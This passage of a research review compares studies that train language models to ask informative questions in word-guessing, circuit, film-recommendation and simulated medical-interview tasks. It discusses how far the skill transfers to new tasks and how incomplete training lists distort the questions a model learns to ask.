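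In Word Guess, the problem was keeping track of what the answers had ruled out. The model trained only on the questions failed to find the word in 155 of 400 games, and in 150 of those, its guesses had already ruled out every word but one. Even the untrained model's guesses narrowed the options to one word within three attempts in 80% of games, but it took 32 attempts on average to find the word. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the answers rather than from asking better questions.

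How the model wrote down its belief also mattered. Li and colleagues first had the model list the remaining words whole, and it solved 22% of a sample of 100 games. Language models process text in fragments that can hide a word's individual letters. When the model spelled out each word and checked it letter by letter, it solved 98% of the same games.

Having the model write down its beliefs also introduces a new kind of error. In about 2% of games, the model wrongly removed the secret word from its written list of possible words or made a similar mistake, then usually repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts. The teaching program never makes this mistake, so the model's training included no examples of recovering from it.

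An experiment by Badola and colleagues suggests that asking questions and making the final recommendation matter about equally for general-purpose models not trained on the film task. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash finish each other's conversations. Alone, Pro scored about 84 out of 100 and Flash about 67. Flash's score rose by about 8 points, to 75.2, when Pro asked the questions, and by about 9, to 75.7, when Pro made the recommendation instead. The benchmark also includes a poor question from a smaller model, Flash-Lite, which was meant to find out whether the user cared about soundtracks but compared two films that both scored highly for their soundtracks.

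### Which teacher to copy

Models did worse on every task when the program that taught them asked random questions, even though it updated its belief in the same way. When the models learned only the questions, their success rate on circuits fell from 92.0% to 50.0%. When they also learned the beliefs, their success rate on films fell from 34.5% to 17.6%, and the share of words found within three attempts fell from 91.7% to 71.3%.

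A more accurate teacher wasn't always better. On circuits, a model trained to copy the questions of a program with exact beliefs reached 64.3%, compared with 92.0% when the program's beliefs were slightly approximate. Li and colleagues suggest that the exact program's choices among equally good questions were harder to predict and so harder to learn, but they didn't test this. Some of the smaller differences between teachers may be noise, because each result comes from a single training run, and two runs on identical Word Guess conversations differed by almost four attempts on average when the models learned only the questions.

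Training a model to imitate a larger language model hardly helped. Llama 3.1 70B played the same training puzzles, with a program ensuring its moves were legal. The model trained on those moves solved no circuits and found the best film 5.2% of the time. It learned to ask well-formed questions, but they were no more informative than the larger model's.

### How far the skill carries over

The researchers disagree about whether a model that learns to ask good questions in one task will ask better questions in another. Kriz and colleagues conclude that information gathering can be a generalisable skill, while Li and colleagues conclude that their models learned procedures specific to each task. Both groups tested their models on new tasks, but one group's new tasks were further from its training tasks than the other's.

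| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kriz and colleagues | Medical guessing games | MediQ, new skin diseases | Correct diagnoses | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Kriz and colleagues | Medical guessing games | MediQ, other specialties | Correct diagnoses | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Hartmann and colleagues, 7B | Everyday guessing games | MediQ | Correct answers | 46.7% | 47.6% |
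| Hartmann and colleagues, 14B | Everyday guessing games | MediQ | Correct answers | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Films and words | Circuits | Questions determined all circuits | 45.7% | 4.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Circuits and films | Words | Found within three attempts | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Circuits and words | Films | Best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% |

For the test on MediQ's simulated patients, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model, rather than using the one they had trained on animals. This copy trained on guessing games about diseases of the skin, nervous system and digestive system, with 50 diseases in each group, taken from MediQ's answer options. The first row of the table covers only cases whose correct diagnosis was not on the training list, though some of the wrong options may have been. The second row covers specialties outside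 the three groups, such as psychiatry and cardiology.

In each interview, the model asked five questions, GPT-5 played the patient, and another copy of GPT-5 made the diagnosis. Only the questions differed between the trained and untrained models, so this is a cleaner test of questioning than most MediQ results. But the trained model led to only four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92, and the standard errors are around 3 percentage points. Because both models interviewed the same patients, the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases changed in each direction. Chance would be unlikely to produce the net gain of nine if it came from nine new successes and no new failures, but could plausibly do so if it came from 20 new successes and 11 new failures. The probability that GPT-5 gave to the correct diagnosis also rose, from 76.0% to 79.2% for skin diseases and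 from 72.8% to 78.1% for the other specialties. These increases make a real improvement more likely, though probably a modest one.

Medical guessing games are fairly similar to MediQ, since both involve asking about symptoms in ordinary language and rely on medical knowledge the model already has. Hartmann and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks, from guessing games about things like fruit and rivers to patient cases, and found almost no change in accuracy. After training, their 7B model was less likely to commit to a wrong answer (33.4% of cases instead of 36.1%), but the 14B model was slightly more likely to do so. The models also had to decide when to stop asking questions and which answer to choose, so better questions may have had less effect on the score.

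The training and test tasks used by Li and colleagues had almost nothing in common. For example, knowing which two films to compare doesn't help with choosing an input for a circuit. Neither formatting nor failed training explains the result, because all the tasks had the same answer format and the models did well on the two tasks they had trained on.

The length of the conversations may explain some of the failure. The model trained on films and words had no training conversations as long as the circuit task's 18 queries. Beyond the lengths in its training data, it repeated earlier queries on 39% of turns, much as the models in *Format Inertia* did in long interviews. But the models also failed a test that involved no conversation. Li and colleagues trained them to pick the most informative of eight listed questions in two tasks and tested them on the third. The improvement didn't meet the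 standard they had set in advance in any of the three combinations, and on circuits the trained model chose worse than the untrained one.

The distance between training and test tasks could explain all of these results, but the studies also differed in how they trained their models. Kriz and colleagues rewarded free-form reasoning, while Li and colleagues had their models imitate fixed calculations, which may be harder to adapt. Gemma's uneven results after training without reasoning suggest that reasoning helps a skill transfer to new tasks. Testing the animal-trained Gemma on MediQ or on the circuits would help distinguish between the two explanations.

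### What a wrong list teaches

Even within one game, a model can learn a poor questioning strategy if the training list is incomplete. Kriz and colleagues trained one version of Gemma on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, telling both only that the target was an animal. With the mammal list, "Is it a mammal?" gets no reward because the answer is always yes, so training never encourages a question that would be a good opening in a real game.

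The model trained on varied animals won 41.3% of its games, and the one trained only on mammals won 16.7%. The mammal-trained model did worse on other targets than it had before training, and it did worse than the first model even on mammals. The researchers suggest that a varied list exposes the model to more of the features that separate one animal from another. Doubling the varied list to 200 made little difference for animals but raised success on plants from 28.0% to 40.7%.

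A list can be useful even if it doesn't include the right answer. In the MediQ test, the trained model appeared to do better even on skin diseases that weren't on its list, perhaps because the 50 listed diseases differ from one another in many of the same ways, such as itching, colour and spread. The list of mammals, by contrast, didn't cover the differences between mammals, birds and insects.

BED-LLM writes its list of possibilities during the conversation, so the model can add a missing one on the next turn. A model trained with an incomplete list keeps the resulting habits until someone retrains it. If a developer's list of headache causes left out giant cell arteritis, the model would get little or no reward in training for asking about pain when chewing, and it might rarely ask that question of a patient who had the disease.
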